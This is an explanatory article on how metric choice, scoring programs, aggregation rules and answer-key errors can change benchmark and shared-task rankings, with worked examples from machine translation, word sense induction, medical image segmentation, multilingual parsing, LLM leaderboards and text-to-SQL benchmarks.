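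In 2024 there were too many entries for people to judge them all, so the organisers also used the automatic ranking to choose which ones they would. They dropped closed systems outside the top third and open ones outside the top two thirds. If the metrics badly underrated a system, as BLEU had underrated Systran, no human judge would have seen its output. The published comparison can therefore reveal systems that the metrics overrated, but it will miss some that they underrated.

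WMT (2026) announced that people would evaluate all of that year's submissions except obviously broken ones, and that it would not release a preliminary automatic ranking. The conference took place in November, and Machine Translate's *WMT26* programme lists the organisers' findings under the subtitle "Contrastive Dynamic Human Evaluation at Scale". So there is no official automatic winner to compare with the human one, but there are new figures on how well metrics reproduce the human ranking.

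*Hy-MT3* (2026), a report by Tencent's translation team, quotes some of these figures from the WMT26 findings. The figures are soft pairwise accuracies. For each pair of systems, this measure compares how much confidence the metric's scores give that one is better with how much the human judgments give, and a value of 1 means perfect agreement.

| Metric | What it does | Agreement with human ranking |
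|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | Language model asked to judge quality | 0.924 |
| chrF | Counts shared sequences of characters | 0.890 |
| spBLEU | BLEU on fragments of words | 0.885 |
| COMET22 | Neural network trained on human ratings | 0.862 |
| xCOMET XXL | Larger network of the same family | 0.822 |
| COMETKiwi22 | Same family, without a reference | 0.724 |

By this measure, a version of BLEU now ranks systems better than the neural metrics that were supposed to replace it. One plausible explanation is that developers have spent years optimising their systems for the neural metrics. In 2025, the WMT organisers supplied COMETKiwi22 scores with most of the recommended training data, and teams could use these scores to select sentences. Another possible explanation is that the references changed. WMT (2026) says in its instructions for the metrics task that any references would be machine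 translations that people had edited or that a program had selected, which could affect word-matching metrics differently from neural ones. The figures alone aren't enough to tell the two explanations apart.

The AI company Cohere also entered WMT26. Its *North Small Translate* (2026) says that xCOMET and MetricX no longer correlate well with human evaluation, so it uses a language model as the judge instead. If other developers start selecting translations with the same judge, its advantage over those metrics may shrink too.

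### Two metrics with opposite preferences

In the cases so far, people could say which translation was better. The 2010 SemEval task on word sense induction used two metrics with different criteria for a good answer, and neither metric was obviously wrong.

A system in this task receives many sentences containing the same word and has to group them by the word's meaning without being told what the possible meanings are. The organisers used V-measure and paired F-score to compare the groups with an answer key.

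V-measure is the harmonic mean of two quantities. Homogeneity is high when each cluster contains only one sense, and completeness is high when all the examples of a sense are in the same cluster. With H standing for entropy, a measure of uncertainty, S for the true senses and C for the clusters:

homogeneity = 1 − H(S|C) / H(S)

completeness = 1 − H(C|S) / H(C)

Paired F-score is based on pairs of sentences instead. Precision is the fraction of pairs in the same cluster that have the same sense, recall is the fraction of same-sense pairs that the system put in the same cluster, and the score is their harmonic mean.

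Suppose a system is given ten sentences with the word "bank", eight about money and two about rivers, and puts each sentence in its own cluster. Every cluster is pure, so homogeneity is 1. The entropy of the ten clusters is 3.32 bits, and knowing the true sense reduces it to 2.60, so completeness is 0.22 and the V-measure is 0.36. The paired F-score is 0 because the system puts no two sentences together.

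Another trivial system puts all ten sentences in one cluster. The cluster then gives no information about a sentence's sense, so homogeneity and V-measure are both 0. But 29 of the 45 sentence pairs share a sense (28 about money and one about rivers), so precision is 29/45, recall is 1, and the paired F-score is 0.78.

| Clustering | V-measure | Paired F-score |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1.00 | 1.00 |
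| One money sentence placed with the rivers | 0.56 | 0.83 |
| Ten clusters of one sentence | 0.36 | 0.00 |
| One cluster of ten sentences | 0.00 | 0.78 |

Both metrics rank the correct answer first and the nearly correct one second, but they rank the two systems that have learned nothing differently. V-measure rewards splitting because small clusters tend to be pure, whereas paired F-score rewards merging because most pairs share a sense when one sense is common.

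Most entries in 2010 were weak enough for this to decide the ranking. A system called Hermit, which made about 11 clusters per word, came first on V-measure with 16.2% and close to last on paired F-score with 26.7%. Duluth-WSI-SVD-Gap, which almost always made one cluster per word, came first on paired F-score with 63.3% and last on V-measure with 0.0%. Neither system beat a trivial baseline on the metric it won. Putting every sentence in its own cluster scored 31.7% on V-measure, and putting all of a word's sentences in one cluster scored 63.5% on paired F-score.

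In a third evaluation, the organisers used part of the data to match clusters to known senses and tested the result on the rest. A third system, UoY, won. Each of the three metrics had a different winner, which suggests that the task had not identified a best system.

### The scoring program

Two researchers who report the same metric may compute it differently. In medical imaging, close variants of the Hausdorff distance, which measures how far apart two outlines are, can produce different winners. BLEU scores depend on how a program splits text into words, so SacreBLEU was created as a standard implementation. Tables compiled by Mathur and colleagues show that, for English to German at WMT 2019 without the outliers, an older BLEU program had a correlation of 0.42 with human scores and SacreBLEU had 0.81. For German to Czech, the older program did better, with 0.92 against 0.74.

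Coreference resolution had a similar problem for years. The task is to find and group the expressions in a text that refer to the same person or thing, such as "Marie Curie", "the physicist" and "she". The CoNLL shared tasks of 2011 and 2012 ranked systems by the average of three metrics. The definitions of two of them, B-cubed and CEAF, did not make clear how to score a system that found expressions outside the answer key or missed some in it. The official scorer handled this by adding and removing expressions until the system's set matched the key's.

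In 2014 Sameer Pradhan, who had organised both tasks, and several colleagues argued that this manipulation was unnecessary and could give misleading results. They published a reference implementation that left the expressions unchanged, and used it to rescore the old submissions. The 2011 winner dropped from 57.8 to 51.5 but stayed first. In the English part of the 2012 task, the winner dropped from 63.4 to 60.7, and the top four systems kept their order.

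So the prizes had gone to the right teams, but comparisons between years were misleading. A system developed after 2014 that scored 62 with the new program would appear to have lost to a 2012 system it had actually beaten. Anyone who copies old scores into a results table needs to check which version of the scorer produced them.

Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard, a ranking of language models, had a scoring problem that changed the order. One of its six tests consisted of 1,324 hard mathematics problems. The scoring program expected each model to end with "Final answer is", followed by the answer. It often marked correct solutions wrong because the model had presented the answer differently, for example in a typeset box. It also failed to recognise some equivalent expressions.

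In February 2025 Hugging Face rescored all 3,751 models with Math-Verify, a program that reads answers in more formats and checks whether two expressions are mathematically equal. On average, models were credited with 61 more correct answers, a gain of 4.66 percentage points. The gains depended on how each model wrote its answers, so the top 20 for mathematics changed substantially. Nvidia's AceMath models took the lead, and models derived from Alibaba's Qwen filled most of the places below them.

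The old scoring penalised models for not following the required format, in a column that readers took to measure mathematical ability. The models had seen examples of the format, so the penalty would be reasonable in a test of following instructions. Scoring programs can also be too lenient, as when weak test suites for code pass faulty programs.

### Choosing the second metric

A researcher with enough metrics to choose from can often find one that ranks a favoured system first. Koehn had 11 for the 2007 campaign, and variants and settings add many more. The simplest protection is to choose the second metric, including the exact program and settings, before seeing how it ranks the systems, and to publish the result whatever it is. A researcher who has already seen the rankings can still report every metric tried.

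The second metric should also address a specific weakness in the first. BLEU gives no credit for paraphrases, so a metric that compares meaning is a natural check on it. TER, which counts the edits needed to turn the output into the reference, is a poor check because it also relies on matching words. Mathur and colleagues found that 80% of BLEU's and TER's errors overlapped. Even among five quite varied metrics, more than half of each one's errors were common to all the others, so agreement between two automatic metrics is weaker evidence than it looks.

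Agreement with human judgments helps in choosing a metric, but it depends on which qualities those judgments emphasised. *Feeding Two Birds or Favoring One?* (2025) argues that WMT's usual test of metrics favours those that give more weight to adequacy than to fluency. CometKiwi 22 XXL beat a version of MetricX trained for the study under that test, but lost to it under a test that balanced the two qualities. Someone who cares mainly about fluency might therefore pick the wrong metric from an official metric ranking.

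Running the metric on a few deliberately useless systems is also worthwhile. If a system that puts all uses of a word in one cluster outscores every entry, as happened on paired F-score in 2010, a small lead on that metric means very little.

The second metric should not be one that any competitor used to train, tune or rerank its system. Metrics based on language models add a further complication because the judge may itself be a competitor. *Hy-MT3* gives scores from two such metrics for the same translations. Tencent's own TransRubric averages the verdicts of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and a Qwen model, while GEMBA, an older method, here uses OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B. These are the top four models overall, all of which reasoned before answering:

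| Model | TransRubric | GEMBA |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 94.09 | 82.68 |
| Kimi-K3.1-Pro | 92.13 | 82.77 |
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 92.08 | 82.96 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.84 | 83.25 |

The order of the top four reverses, but their GEMBA scores are within 0.6 points of each other, so their order on that metric may be mostly noise. The DeepSeek model that leads on TransRubric is also one of its two judges, which is a reason for caution but doesn't prove that it favours its own work. Among models that answer without reasoning, the same DeepSeek model scores below four others on TransRubric. Tencent's main claim still holds, since its largest model comes first in that group on both metrics.

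A third automatic metric would not settle which of those four systems is best. Callison-Burch and colleagues proposed that, when BLEU might have misjudged a result, people should evaluate the particular improvement in question. The same approach works for a disputed ranking. People need to judge only the systems that the metrics rank in different orders, preferably on the sentences where the scores differ most. Judging a random sample as well would show how common such sentences are.

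## Combining scores across test cases, tasks and languages

Even when everyone accepts the metric, the organiser still has to turn many scores into one ranking, and the rule for doing so can decide the winner. Suppose two systems each outline a tumour in five scans and get a score between 0 and 1 for every scan:

| System | Scans 1–4 (each) | Scan 5 | Mean | Median | Average rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
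| A | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.76 | 0.90 | 1.2 |
| B | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.85 | 1.8 |

B wins on the mean because A trails by 0.60 on the fifth scan and leads by only 0.05 on each of the others. A wins on the median, which doesn't depend on how low the worst score is. A also wins on average rank, since losing a scan by 0.60 drops A one place on that scan, the same as losing by 0.05.

A could win on the mean by leaving out the fifth scan. If the organiser averages only the scans a team submits, A gets 0.90 for its four scans and B gets 0.84 for its five. Counting the missing scan as zero would bring A down to 0.72.

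Which system is better depends on how it will be used. A radiologist who checks every outline might prefer A, because its one failure is easy to spot and the other four outlines need less correction. B is safer if nobody checks the outlines.

Maier-Hein and colleagues tested how much such choices matter. Of the imaging tasks in their survey that ranked systems on a single metric, 76% averaged each system's scores before ranking, and 1% ranked the systems on each case first. Organisers who combined several metrics used 10 different methods to reach a final rank. For the 56 segmentation tasks from 2015, the researchers changed one choice at a time and recomputed the ranking.

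### Dice and the Hausdorff distance

Every segmentation task in 2015 used the Dice coefficient, which measures overlap. If A is the set of voxels (three-dimensional pixels) that the algorithm marks and G is the set marked in the reference, then

Dice = 2|A ∩ G| / (|A| + |G|)

*Understanding metric-related pitfalls in image analysis validation* (Reinke, Tizabi and colleagues, 2024) points out that Dice depends only on how many voxels overlap, so it doesn't measure whether the boundary is right. For a tumour of 1,000 voxels, an algorithm that marks 1,000 voxels, 900 of them correctly, has a Dice score of 0.90 wherever the errors are.

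The Hausdorff distance measures how far the algorithm's outline is from the reference outline. It is the largest distance from any point on either outline to the nearest point on the other, so a single stray speck far from the tumour can determine the whole score. The 95% variant takes the 95th percentile of the distances in each direction instead of the maximum, then keeps the larger of the two results. The organisers of a brain-scan challenge chose this variant because the maximum is so sensitive to outliers, according to *MRBrainS Challenge*.

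Suppose an algorithm's outline has 100 points, of which 97 are within 1 mm of the reference and three belong to a speck 60 mm away. If every reference point is also within 1 mm of the outline, the Hausdorff distance is 60 mm and the 95% variant is 1 mm. A rival that is 5 mm off everywhere gets 5 mm on both, so it wins by a wide margin on the Hausdorff distance and loses on the variant. Something similar may explain the 2015 task in which the last-placed of ten algorithms came first when Maier-Hein and colleagues switched to the variant. A speck in the reference can also distort the Hausdorff distance, because even an excellent outline is then far from one of the reference points.

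As with BLEU, scoring programs differ in how they compute these distances. Podobnik and Vrtovec (2024), in *Understanding implementation pitfalls of distance-based metrics for image segmentation*, ran 11 open-source tools on the same breast-tumour and organ outlines and found differences of more than 100 mm in the Hausdorff distance. One tool ignored the physical size of the voxels. For the 95% variant, one tool averaged the percentiles from the two directions instead of taking the larger, as the usual definition does. With percentiles of 10 mm and 2 mm, it would report 6 mm instead of 10 mm. Switching tools could by itself produce a statistically significant improvement on the same outlines.

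### How stable the 2015 rankings were

Switching from the mean to the median substantially changed the 2015 rankings, and in some tasks almost every team changed position. Maier-Hein and colleagues also used the bootstrap to test how stable the winner was under each rule. For Dice, the winner kept first place significantly more often with the mean than with the median, and more often when they averaged scores before ranking than when they ranked teams on each scan first.

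This result comes from those 56 tasks and may not hold for other data. In the five-scan example, B would keep first place on the mean in about 67% of redraws, because the other 33% don't include the fifth scan. A would keep first place on the median in about 94%. Stability alone is also a poor reason to choose a rule, since A's win on the median is more secure because the median ignores A's failure on that scan.

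The rankings were also sensitive to individual scans. Leaving out one scan put another team first in up to 16% of cases, and in one task two thirds of the losing teams could reach first place this way. Across 1,000 resamples of the scans, the winner's position was stable in only 21% of tasks with Dice, 11% with the Hausdorff distance and 9% with its 95% variant. In the median task, 15% of the losing teams came first in at least 1% of the Dice resamples. Some of this instability may come from near-ties between two leaders well ahead of the rest.

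A significance test between the top two doesn't remove the problem. Maier-Hein and colleagues found tasks where the winner's lead was highly significant but the ranking varied a lot between redraws, and tasks where the opposite was true. Some later organisers have still built such tests into the ranking. *Rapid Artificial Intelligence Solutions in a Pandemic* (Roth, Xu and colleagues, 2021) describes a 2020 challenge on lung scans whose organisers ranked 98 algorithms by comparing every pair with a Wilcoxon signed-rank test. Choosing this test also means choosing an aggregation rule, and the result can differ from a ranking by mean score because the test orders the differences by size but doesn't use the sizes themselves. If systems A and B had 50 scans in the same proportions as in the example, the test would find A better, with a one-sided p-value of about 0.03, although B's mean would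 still be 0.08 higher.

The choice of annotator mattered too. Four of the 2015 tasks had reference outlines from more than one person, which allowed 13 comparisons between annotators. The ranking differed in 15% of these comparisons with Dice, 46% with the Hausdorff distance and 62% with its 95% variant. The lowest Kendall's tau was 0.78 with Dice and −0.02 with the Hausdorff distance. The evidence is thin because 10 of the 13 comparisons come from a single task with five annotators. More evidence is hard to gather because, for 62% of segmentation tasks, it was unclear how many people had drawn the reference.

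### Leaving out the worst cases

Maier-Hein and colleagues tested whether teams could gain by withholding results. For each losing algorithm in turn, they removed its results on every scan where its Dice score was below 0.5, then compared the average of its remaining scores with the other algorithms' full averages. They assumed that a team could recognise such failures by eye, without seeing the reference. Of the 419 losing algorithms, 25% would have come first. In 9% of the 56 tasks, any team could have won this way.

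The researchers did not accuse any team of doing this. Software that crashes on difficult scans would have the same effect by accident.

With Dice, the organiser can simply count a missing outline as zero. The Hausdorff distance has no fixed worst value, so the organiser has to choose a penalty. Ranking the systems on each scan avoids having to choose a value, because a system with no result can be placed last. In the five-scan example, A is already last on the fifth scan, so it would gain nothing by withholding its outline.

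In the study's survey, 92% of 295 respondents agreed that the design of challenges should improve. The MICCAI conference included the team's list of design details in its 2018 application form for challenges.

### What counts as one case

An organiser also has to decide what to average over. Reinke and colleagues note that TorchMetrics, a popular scoring library, by default pools the voxels of all images before it computes Dice. Suppose one scan has a tumour of 10,000 voxels, and an algorithm marks 10,000 voxels with 9,500 correct. A second scan has a tumour of 100 voxels, and the algorithm marks no voxels. Averaging the two scans' Dice scores gives (0.95 + 0)/2, or about 0.48. Pooling the voxels gives 19,000/20,100, or about 0.95, so missing the second tumour barely lowers the score. A plain average over images can instead give one patient too much weight, because a patient who contributes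 many images counts many times.

Averaging scores over test sets gives more weight to languages that have several. Anastasopoulos (2019), in *A note on evaluating multilingual benchmarks*, observed that organisers often average this way. One of the 2019 tasks in SIGMORPHON, a series on word forms, used 107 treebanks (collections of grammatically annotated sentences) for 66 languages, including five each for English and Czech.

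Anastasopoulos illustrated this with published scores for two parsers, UDify and UDPipe, on five Czech treebanks, two Polish ones and one North Sami one. Each score is the percentage of words that the parser attaches to the right word with the right grammatical relation.

| Average over | UDify | UDPipe |
|---|---|---|
| 8 treebanks | 88.4 | 87.6 |
| 3 languages | 83.4 | 85.1 |
| 2 language families | 79.3 | 82.5 |

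UDify scores higher than UDPipe on Czech but 7.4 points lower on North Sami. North Sami makes up an eighth of the first average, a third of the second, and half of the third, which groups Czech and Polish together as Slavic languages. Anastasopoulos chose these treebanks to exaggerate the effect and had to estimate one of UDPipe's scores.

In real shared tasks the effect was milder. Anastasopoulos recomputed the 2018 CoNLL task, in which systems parsed raw text in many languages, and these are the positions of the top eight:

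| System | Average over test sets | Average over languages | Average over families |
|---|---|---|---|
| HIT-SCIR | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| TurkuNLP | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| UDPipe | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| LATTICE | 4 | 6 | 7 |
| ICS | 5 | 8 | 8 |
| CEA | 6 | 4 | 3 |
| Uppsala | 7 | 7 | 4 |
| Stanford | 8 | 5 | 6 |

The winner led by more than 2.5 points and stayed first. The systems in third to eighth place were within 0.9 points of each other, and most of them changed rank. Between the first and last columns, 8 of the 28 pairs of systems change order, so tau for these eight systems is only 0.43, even though the top two are the same.

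The 2019 SIGMORPHON results were similar. The winners in inflection and lemmatisation stayed first under both alternative averages. In morphological analysis, the top two systems swapped places, but they had been only 0.04 points apart. The new leader had also used outside data.

Averaging over families also has a drawback: a family with one test language counts as much as a family with many. Anastasopoulos's own team had won the inflection task, but its system got only 6% right in Murrinh-patha, where a baseline system got 48%. Murrinh-patha was the only Southern Daly language in the test, so in a family average it has the same weight as all 12 Turkic languages together. The best average depends on whether the claim is about typical test data, languages or linguistic variety, and publishing the separate family scores lets readers choose.

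The organisers did publish them the following year. The tables in *SIGMORPHON 2020 Shared Task 0* (2020) also contain a real case of the disagreement between A and B. On the five Austronesian languages, one baseline had an average rank of 1.6 and an accuracy of 82.8%, while another had an average rank of 6.0 but a slightly higher accuracy of 82.9%.

### Arrow's theorem for benchmarks

One might hope to find a rule without such defects. In 1950 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that this is impossible for rules that combine rankings, at least if the rule has to meet a few modest demands. Arrow was writing about elections. Zhang and Hardt (2024), in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, restated the theorem with tasks as voters and models as candidates. No rule that turns the tasks' rankings into one overall ranking can satisfy all of these conditions:

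- **Universality:** the rule works for any combination of task rankings, with at least three models.
- **Pareto efficiency:** if one model beats another on every task, it ranks higher overall.
- **Independence of irrelevant alternatives:** the overall order of two models depends only on how the tasks order those two.
- **Non-dictatorship:** no single task always determines the overall order.

In a standard proof, a group of tasks is decisive if any model that beats another on all of them must rank above it overall, whatever the results on the remaining tasks. By Pareto efficiency, the group of all tasks is decisive. Take any decisive group with at least two tasks and split it in two. Suppose three models rank X, Y, Z on the tasks in one part, Y, Z, X on those in the other part, and Z, X, Y on all tasks outside the group.

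Both parts rank Y above Z, so Y must be above Z overall. If Y is also above X overall, the overall ranking agrees with the part that has the order Y, Z, X, even though every other task ranks X above Y. Otherwise, X is at least level with Y and therefore above Z, which agrees with the part that has the order X, Y, Z, even though every other task ranks Z above X. By independence, the same part decides the order of that pair wherever the other models are ranked, and a similar argument extends this to every pair. One of the two smaller parts is therefore decisive by itself. Repeating the split eventually leaves a single decisive task, which is a dictator.

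Many benchmarks rank models by win rate, the share of comparisons with other models that a model wins across all tasks. This always gives an order but violates independence, because adding a model can change the order of the others. Zhang and Hardt give an example with three models and nine tasks. From best to worst, the order is 1, 2, 3 on four tasks; 2, 3, 1 on three; and 3, 1, 2 on two. Models 1 and 2 tie for first place with 10 wins each, and model 3 has 7. Adding a fourth model that loses to model 2 on all nine tasks but to model 1 on only six puts model 2 ahead of model 1 by 19 wins to 16, even though the original three models keep the same order on every task. (The paper prints 17 for model 1, an error that doesn't affect the ranking.)

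Pairwise majority places one model above another if it wins on more tasks. This method satisfies independence but may not produce an overall ranking. In the same example, model 1 beats model 2 on six tasks, model 2 beats model 3 on seven, and model 3 beats model 1 on five.

Arrow's theorem doesn't apply to averages of raw scores, and adding a model doesn't change any other model's average. But averaging gives a point on one task the same weight as a point on another, so a task where scores range over 40 points will usually affect the ranking far more than one where they range over four.

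### Diversity and stability

Zhang and Hardt wanted to know how serious these problems are in existing benchmarks. They measured how much the tasks in a benchmark disagree, which they call diversity. For n tasks and m models, add up each model's ranks over all tasks, and let S be the sum of the squared differences between these totals and their average. Then

diversity = 1 − 12S / (n²(m³ − m))

Diversity is 0 if all tasks rank the models the same way and close to 1 if the rankings show almost no agreement. In the example with three models and nine tasks, the rank totals are 17, 17 and 20, so S is 6 and diversity is about 0.96.

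They then looked for changes that should be irrelevant but alter the overall ranking as much as possible. For benchmarks that average scores, they replaced some of a task's correct labels with random ones. This moves every model's score towards the score for guessing, which narrows the gaps between models without changing the models' order on that task. Suppose model X scores 90 and 70 on two yes-or-no tasks and model Y scores 80 and 76, so X leads on average by 80 to 78. Randomising half the labels of the first task lowers the scores on it to 70 and 65, and Y then leads by 70.5 to 70.

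Across seven such benchmarks, the more the tasks disagreed (their "diversity"), the more the ranking could change, with a correlation of 0.96. GLUE, a set of nine language-understanding tests, had a diversity of 0.16, and tau between its old and new rankings was still 0.78 in the worst case found. (Zhang and Hardt use a scale where 0 means the same order. The values here are converted to the usual scale, where 1 does.) An early version of the Open LLM Leaderboard had a diversity of 0.82, and its tau fell to −0.08. One of its 100 models moved by about 85 places.

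For 11 benchmarks based on win rate, the researchers searched for the lower-ranked models whose addition would most change the order of the top 20% of models. In more than half of these benchmarks, at least one leading model could move at least half the length of the list. The correlation with diversity was weaker, at 0.61, perhaps partly because the researchers had to fill in missing scores.

An algorithm searched for these worst cases, and in the main test it could leave as little as 1% of a task's labels intact. Shrinking the gaps on a task also amounts to giving it less weight, which some people would consider a relevant change. Even when at least half the labels had to stay intact, tau for the Open LLM Leaderboard could drop to 0.74. Some trade-off is unavoidable, because the weights hardly matter when rankings are similar across tasks but can decide the winner when they differ. A designer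 who adds varied tasks to get a fuller picture will therefore get an overall ranking that depends more on how the tasks are weighted.

Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Arrow*, reply that universality is unrealistic because real rankings don't come in every possible combination. They identify patterns under which pairwise majority meets all the other conditions. In one pattern, single-peakedness, the models can be ordered along a line, for example from small to large, so that each ranking puts one model first and places the others lower the further they are from it on either side. This rules out the cyclic pattern in Arrow's proof.

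They tested this on HELM, a suite that records the accuracy, speed and output length of language models on exam questions in 57 subjects, with metrics in place of voters. Pairwise majority gave a consistent order in 94% of nearly 200,000 combinations of subject, models and metrics, compared with 67% for random rankings. However, most of the model sets were small, and four of the six metrics were versions of accuracy. The order was always consistent with three accuracy metrics, but only 81% of the time with one accuracy metric and two efficiency metrics. Inconsistent orders are therefore less common than the theorem alone would suggest, but they are still most likely when the metrics measure different things.

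The same study gives a realistic example of a new model changing the order of the others. On world history questions, Claude 3 Opus was third of 15 models by average rank over the three criteria, and GPT-3.5 was fifth. Adding Llama 2, which was less accurate than all of them, dropped Claude to fifth, behind GPT-3.5. Llama 2 was faster than Claude but slower than GPT-3.5, so of the two, only Claude lost a place on speed. Such reversals were possible in 44 of the 57 subjects.

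When there is no consistent order, Gordienko and colleagues suggest looking for a model that beats every other model by majority. If there is none, the organiser can publish the smallest group of models whose members all beat every model outside it. On OpenML, a collection of machine-learning datasets, 40 of 80 datasets gave a consistent order and another 21 had a single model that beat all others. For 18 of the remaining 19, the smallest such group was smaller than the full set of models.

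Win rate can be harder to rig than the mean, median or pairwise majority, an advantage that Arrow's conditions leave out. Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues (2026) calculated how many of the 24 tasks in BIG-Bench Hard, a set of reasoning tests, a developer would have to train on to put a given model first (*How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?*). The median number of tasks was 22 with win rate, 13 with the mean, and 12 with the median or pairwise majority.

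## Correcting the answer key

Mistakes in an answer key usually lower the scores of good systems, but they don't always change the order. Suppose a share e of the key's answers is wrong. Where the key is right, a system earns credit at the rate of its true accuracy, a. Where the key is wrong, the system earns credit only by making the same mistake, which it does with probability m. If the system is equally accurate on both groups of items, its expected score is

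observed score = (1 − e) × a + e × m

If m is the same for every system, the second term adds the same amount to every score, so the ranking doesn't change, but the gaps between systems still shrink. With half the key wrong, a true lead of 10 points becomes an observed lead of 5, and the organiser needs about four times as many items to distinguish that lead from chance.

Errors in an answer key can reverse the order of two systems if one repeats those errors more often than the other. For example, suppose that half of the key's answers are wrong (e = 0.5), and that system A has a true accuracy of 80% and system B 70%. A gives the key's wrong answer on 5% of the mislabeled items (m = 0.05), and B does so on 25% (m = 0.25). A's observed score is then 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.425, and B's is 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.475, so B scores 5 points higher despite its lower true accuracy.

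More generally, B overtakes A when

(m of B − m of A) / (a of A − a of B) > (1 − e) / e

The right-hand side is 1 when half the key is wrong and 9 when a tenth is wrong. With a tenth wrong, a true lead of 10 points is practically safe, because B's m would have to be 90 points higher than A's, but a lead of 1 point disappears if B's m is just over 9 points higher. A key with a few mistakes can therefore reorder systems that are nearly tied, but not systems that are far apart.

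Weak systems make more errors and so have more chances to match a wrong key, but this alone doesn't reverse the order unless at least half the key is wrong. Suppose a system's true accuracy is a, a share e of the key is wrong, and the same share s of every system's errors matches the key's. Where the key is wrong, the system then matches it at a rate of m = s(1 − a). Its observed score is es + (1 − e − es)a, which still rises with a whenever e is below one half. For a weaker system B to outscore a stronger system A, B's errors have to resemble the key's more closely than A's do. This could happen if B learned from the people who wrote the key.

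### Two text-to-SQL benchmarks

A text-to-SQL system turns a question in plain English into a query in SQL, the standard database language. The scorer runs the system's query and a reference query on the same database and gives credit if the results match. Jin and Zhu (2026), in *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards*, worked with two colleagues at the University of Illinois to audit two widely used benchmarks. They found errors in 263 of the 498 questions in BIRD Mini-Dev (52.8%). In Spider 2.0-Snow, they found errors in 76 of the 121 questions with public reference queries (62.8%). They sorted the errors into four types:

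| Type of error | Example from BIRD | Share of BIRD's flawed questions |
|---|---|---|
| The query doesn't do what the question asks | The question excludes the limits of a range, but the query includes them | 29% |
| The query misreads the data | The query treats anyone who edited a post as its author | 58% |
| The query relies on a factual mistake | The query counts kindergarten pupils in "grades 1 through 12" | 11% |
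| The question is ambiguous | "Doctor's diagnosis" could mean a column in either of two tables | 30% |

The shares add up to more than 100% because some questions have several errors. The totals also include vague questions whose reference query is defensible, so they overstate the share of reference queries that are simply wrong. For Spider 2.0-Snow, Jin and Zhu used the reference queries as of August 2025. The benchmark's makers updated those queries on 29 October 2025, so the 62.8% may no longer hold.

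To see how the errors affected the ranking, the researchers drew 100 questions at random from BIRD's full development set of 1,534 and corrected the 48 that had errors. They then ran 16 open-source systems on the original and corrected versions. The systems moved five places on average and as many as nine. CHESS rose from 62% to 81% and moved from seventh place to a tie for first with GenaSQL. The previous leader, Contextual-SQL, dropped to seventh, and the runner-up to 11th. GSR fell from fourth to 13th even though its score improved slightly, because other systems gained much more.

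Comparing CHESS with SFT CodeS-15B, which dropped from 56% to 52%, suggests that m differed between systems. In several reference queries, the annotators had left out DISTINCT, a keyword that stops SQL from counting the same thing twice. CHESS included it on five such questions and got no credit under the old key. SFT CodeS left it out on two of the five, as the annotators had, and got credit. "SFT" stands for supervised fine-tuning, so the model may have learned this omission from BIRD's training examples.

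The published counts allow a rough check of the formula. On the 48 corrected questions, CHESS lost credit on 4 and SFT CodeS on 13, so m is about 0.08 for CHESS and 0.27 for SFT CodeS. With e = 0.48 and the corrected scores as a, the formula predicts old scores of 46% and 40%. The actual old scores were 62% and 56%, so both predictions are 16 points too low, partly because systems got the same verdict on many of the corrected questions before and after the correction. The formula correctly predicts the 6-point gap between the systems, though with only two systems that may be luck. The estimate of m for SFT CodeS may also be too high, because on 10 of its 13 losses the researchers had changed the question or its hint as well as the query.

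### How far to trust the new order

On a test of only 100 questions, the standard error at 80% accuracy is 4 points, so many of the 16 systems are too close to separate. The researchers checked whether the small sample had changed the order. With the old key, the Spearman correlation between the ranking on the 100 questions and the ranking on the full development set was 0.85. The correlation between the rankings on the old and corrected versions of the 100 questions was only 0.32. With 16 systems, a rough 95% interval around 0.32 runs from −0.2 to 0.7, which is still below 0.85. The corrections therefore probably changed the order more than the sampling did. The corrected order is still uncertain, and the tie at 81% doesn't establish that CHESS and GenaSQL are the best of the 16.

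Besides correcting the answer key, the researchers reworded 19 questions and corrected the hints that came with 17. For 6 questions, they also added rows to the database, because some wrong queries had happened to return the right result. One question asked for the slowest third lap at the French Grand Prix. The reference query sorted the lap times as text, which ranks 11 minutes as faster than 2 minutes because "1" comes before "2". No lap in the data was long enough to expose the mistake, so the researchers added a fictional driver who took 11 minutes.

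In a further test, people corrected only the SQL and left the questions as they were. The resulting ranking had a correlation of just 0.59 with the ranking from the fully corrected benchmark. So part of the change in rankings came from clearer questions, and two reasonable ways of repairing the same benchmark can produce quite different rankings.

### Wrong labels that barely changed the order

Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, found a much more stable ranking on ImageNet-Hard, an image-recognition benchmark with many wrong labels. Its images come from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and similar datasets, and were chosen because a model called CLIP misclassified them in all of 324 zoomed crops. About half are from ImageNet's validation set, for which other researchers had since drawn and labelled a box around every noticeable object. Of the 5,464 images Guo could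 check against these new labels, 32% had no correct label among the accepted answers.

Guo rescored 103 models. Under lenient scoring, which accepts both the old and new labels, the best model's score rose 8 points to 70.5%, and Kendall's tau between the old and new rankings was 0.95. On the whole benchmark, where Guo had to rely on AI judges for the images from other sources, the best score rose 13.3 points and tau was 0.90. No model in the top ten moved more than one place.

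Lenient scoring can't remove any advantage from repeating the key's mistakes, because it still gives credit for them. Guo's strict scoring accepts only the classes that people found in the image. With strict scoring, the best model's score rose from 64.3% to 65.3% on the 4,767 images that contain at least one ImageNet class. It gained about 9 points from images where the old label was wrong or incomplete, but lost about 8 points that it had earned by naming things that weren't there. Even so, tau was 0.93, and models in the top ten moved by at most two places.

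The formula explains part of the difference from BIRD. With 32% of the key wrong, a weaker model overtakes a stronger one only if its advantage in m is more than 2.1 times its deficit in accuracy. With 48% wrong, as in the BIRD sample, that threshold falls to 1.1 times. The models also covered a much wider range of ability, from the early network AlexNet to recent ones. Chance also affects scores less with thousands of images than with 100 questions.

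The values of m may also have been similar. On 697 images that contain no ImageNet class, the best model still gave the official label 50.8% of the time, which is hard to explain unless it had learned the labellers' habits. Of the 103 models, 81 had learned from ImageNet's own labels. If most of these models repeat the labels' mistakes about equally often, the formula predicts a stable order. Guo doesn't report this rate for every model, so this explanation is a guess.

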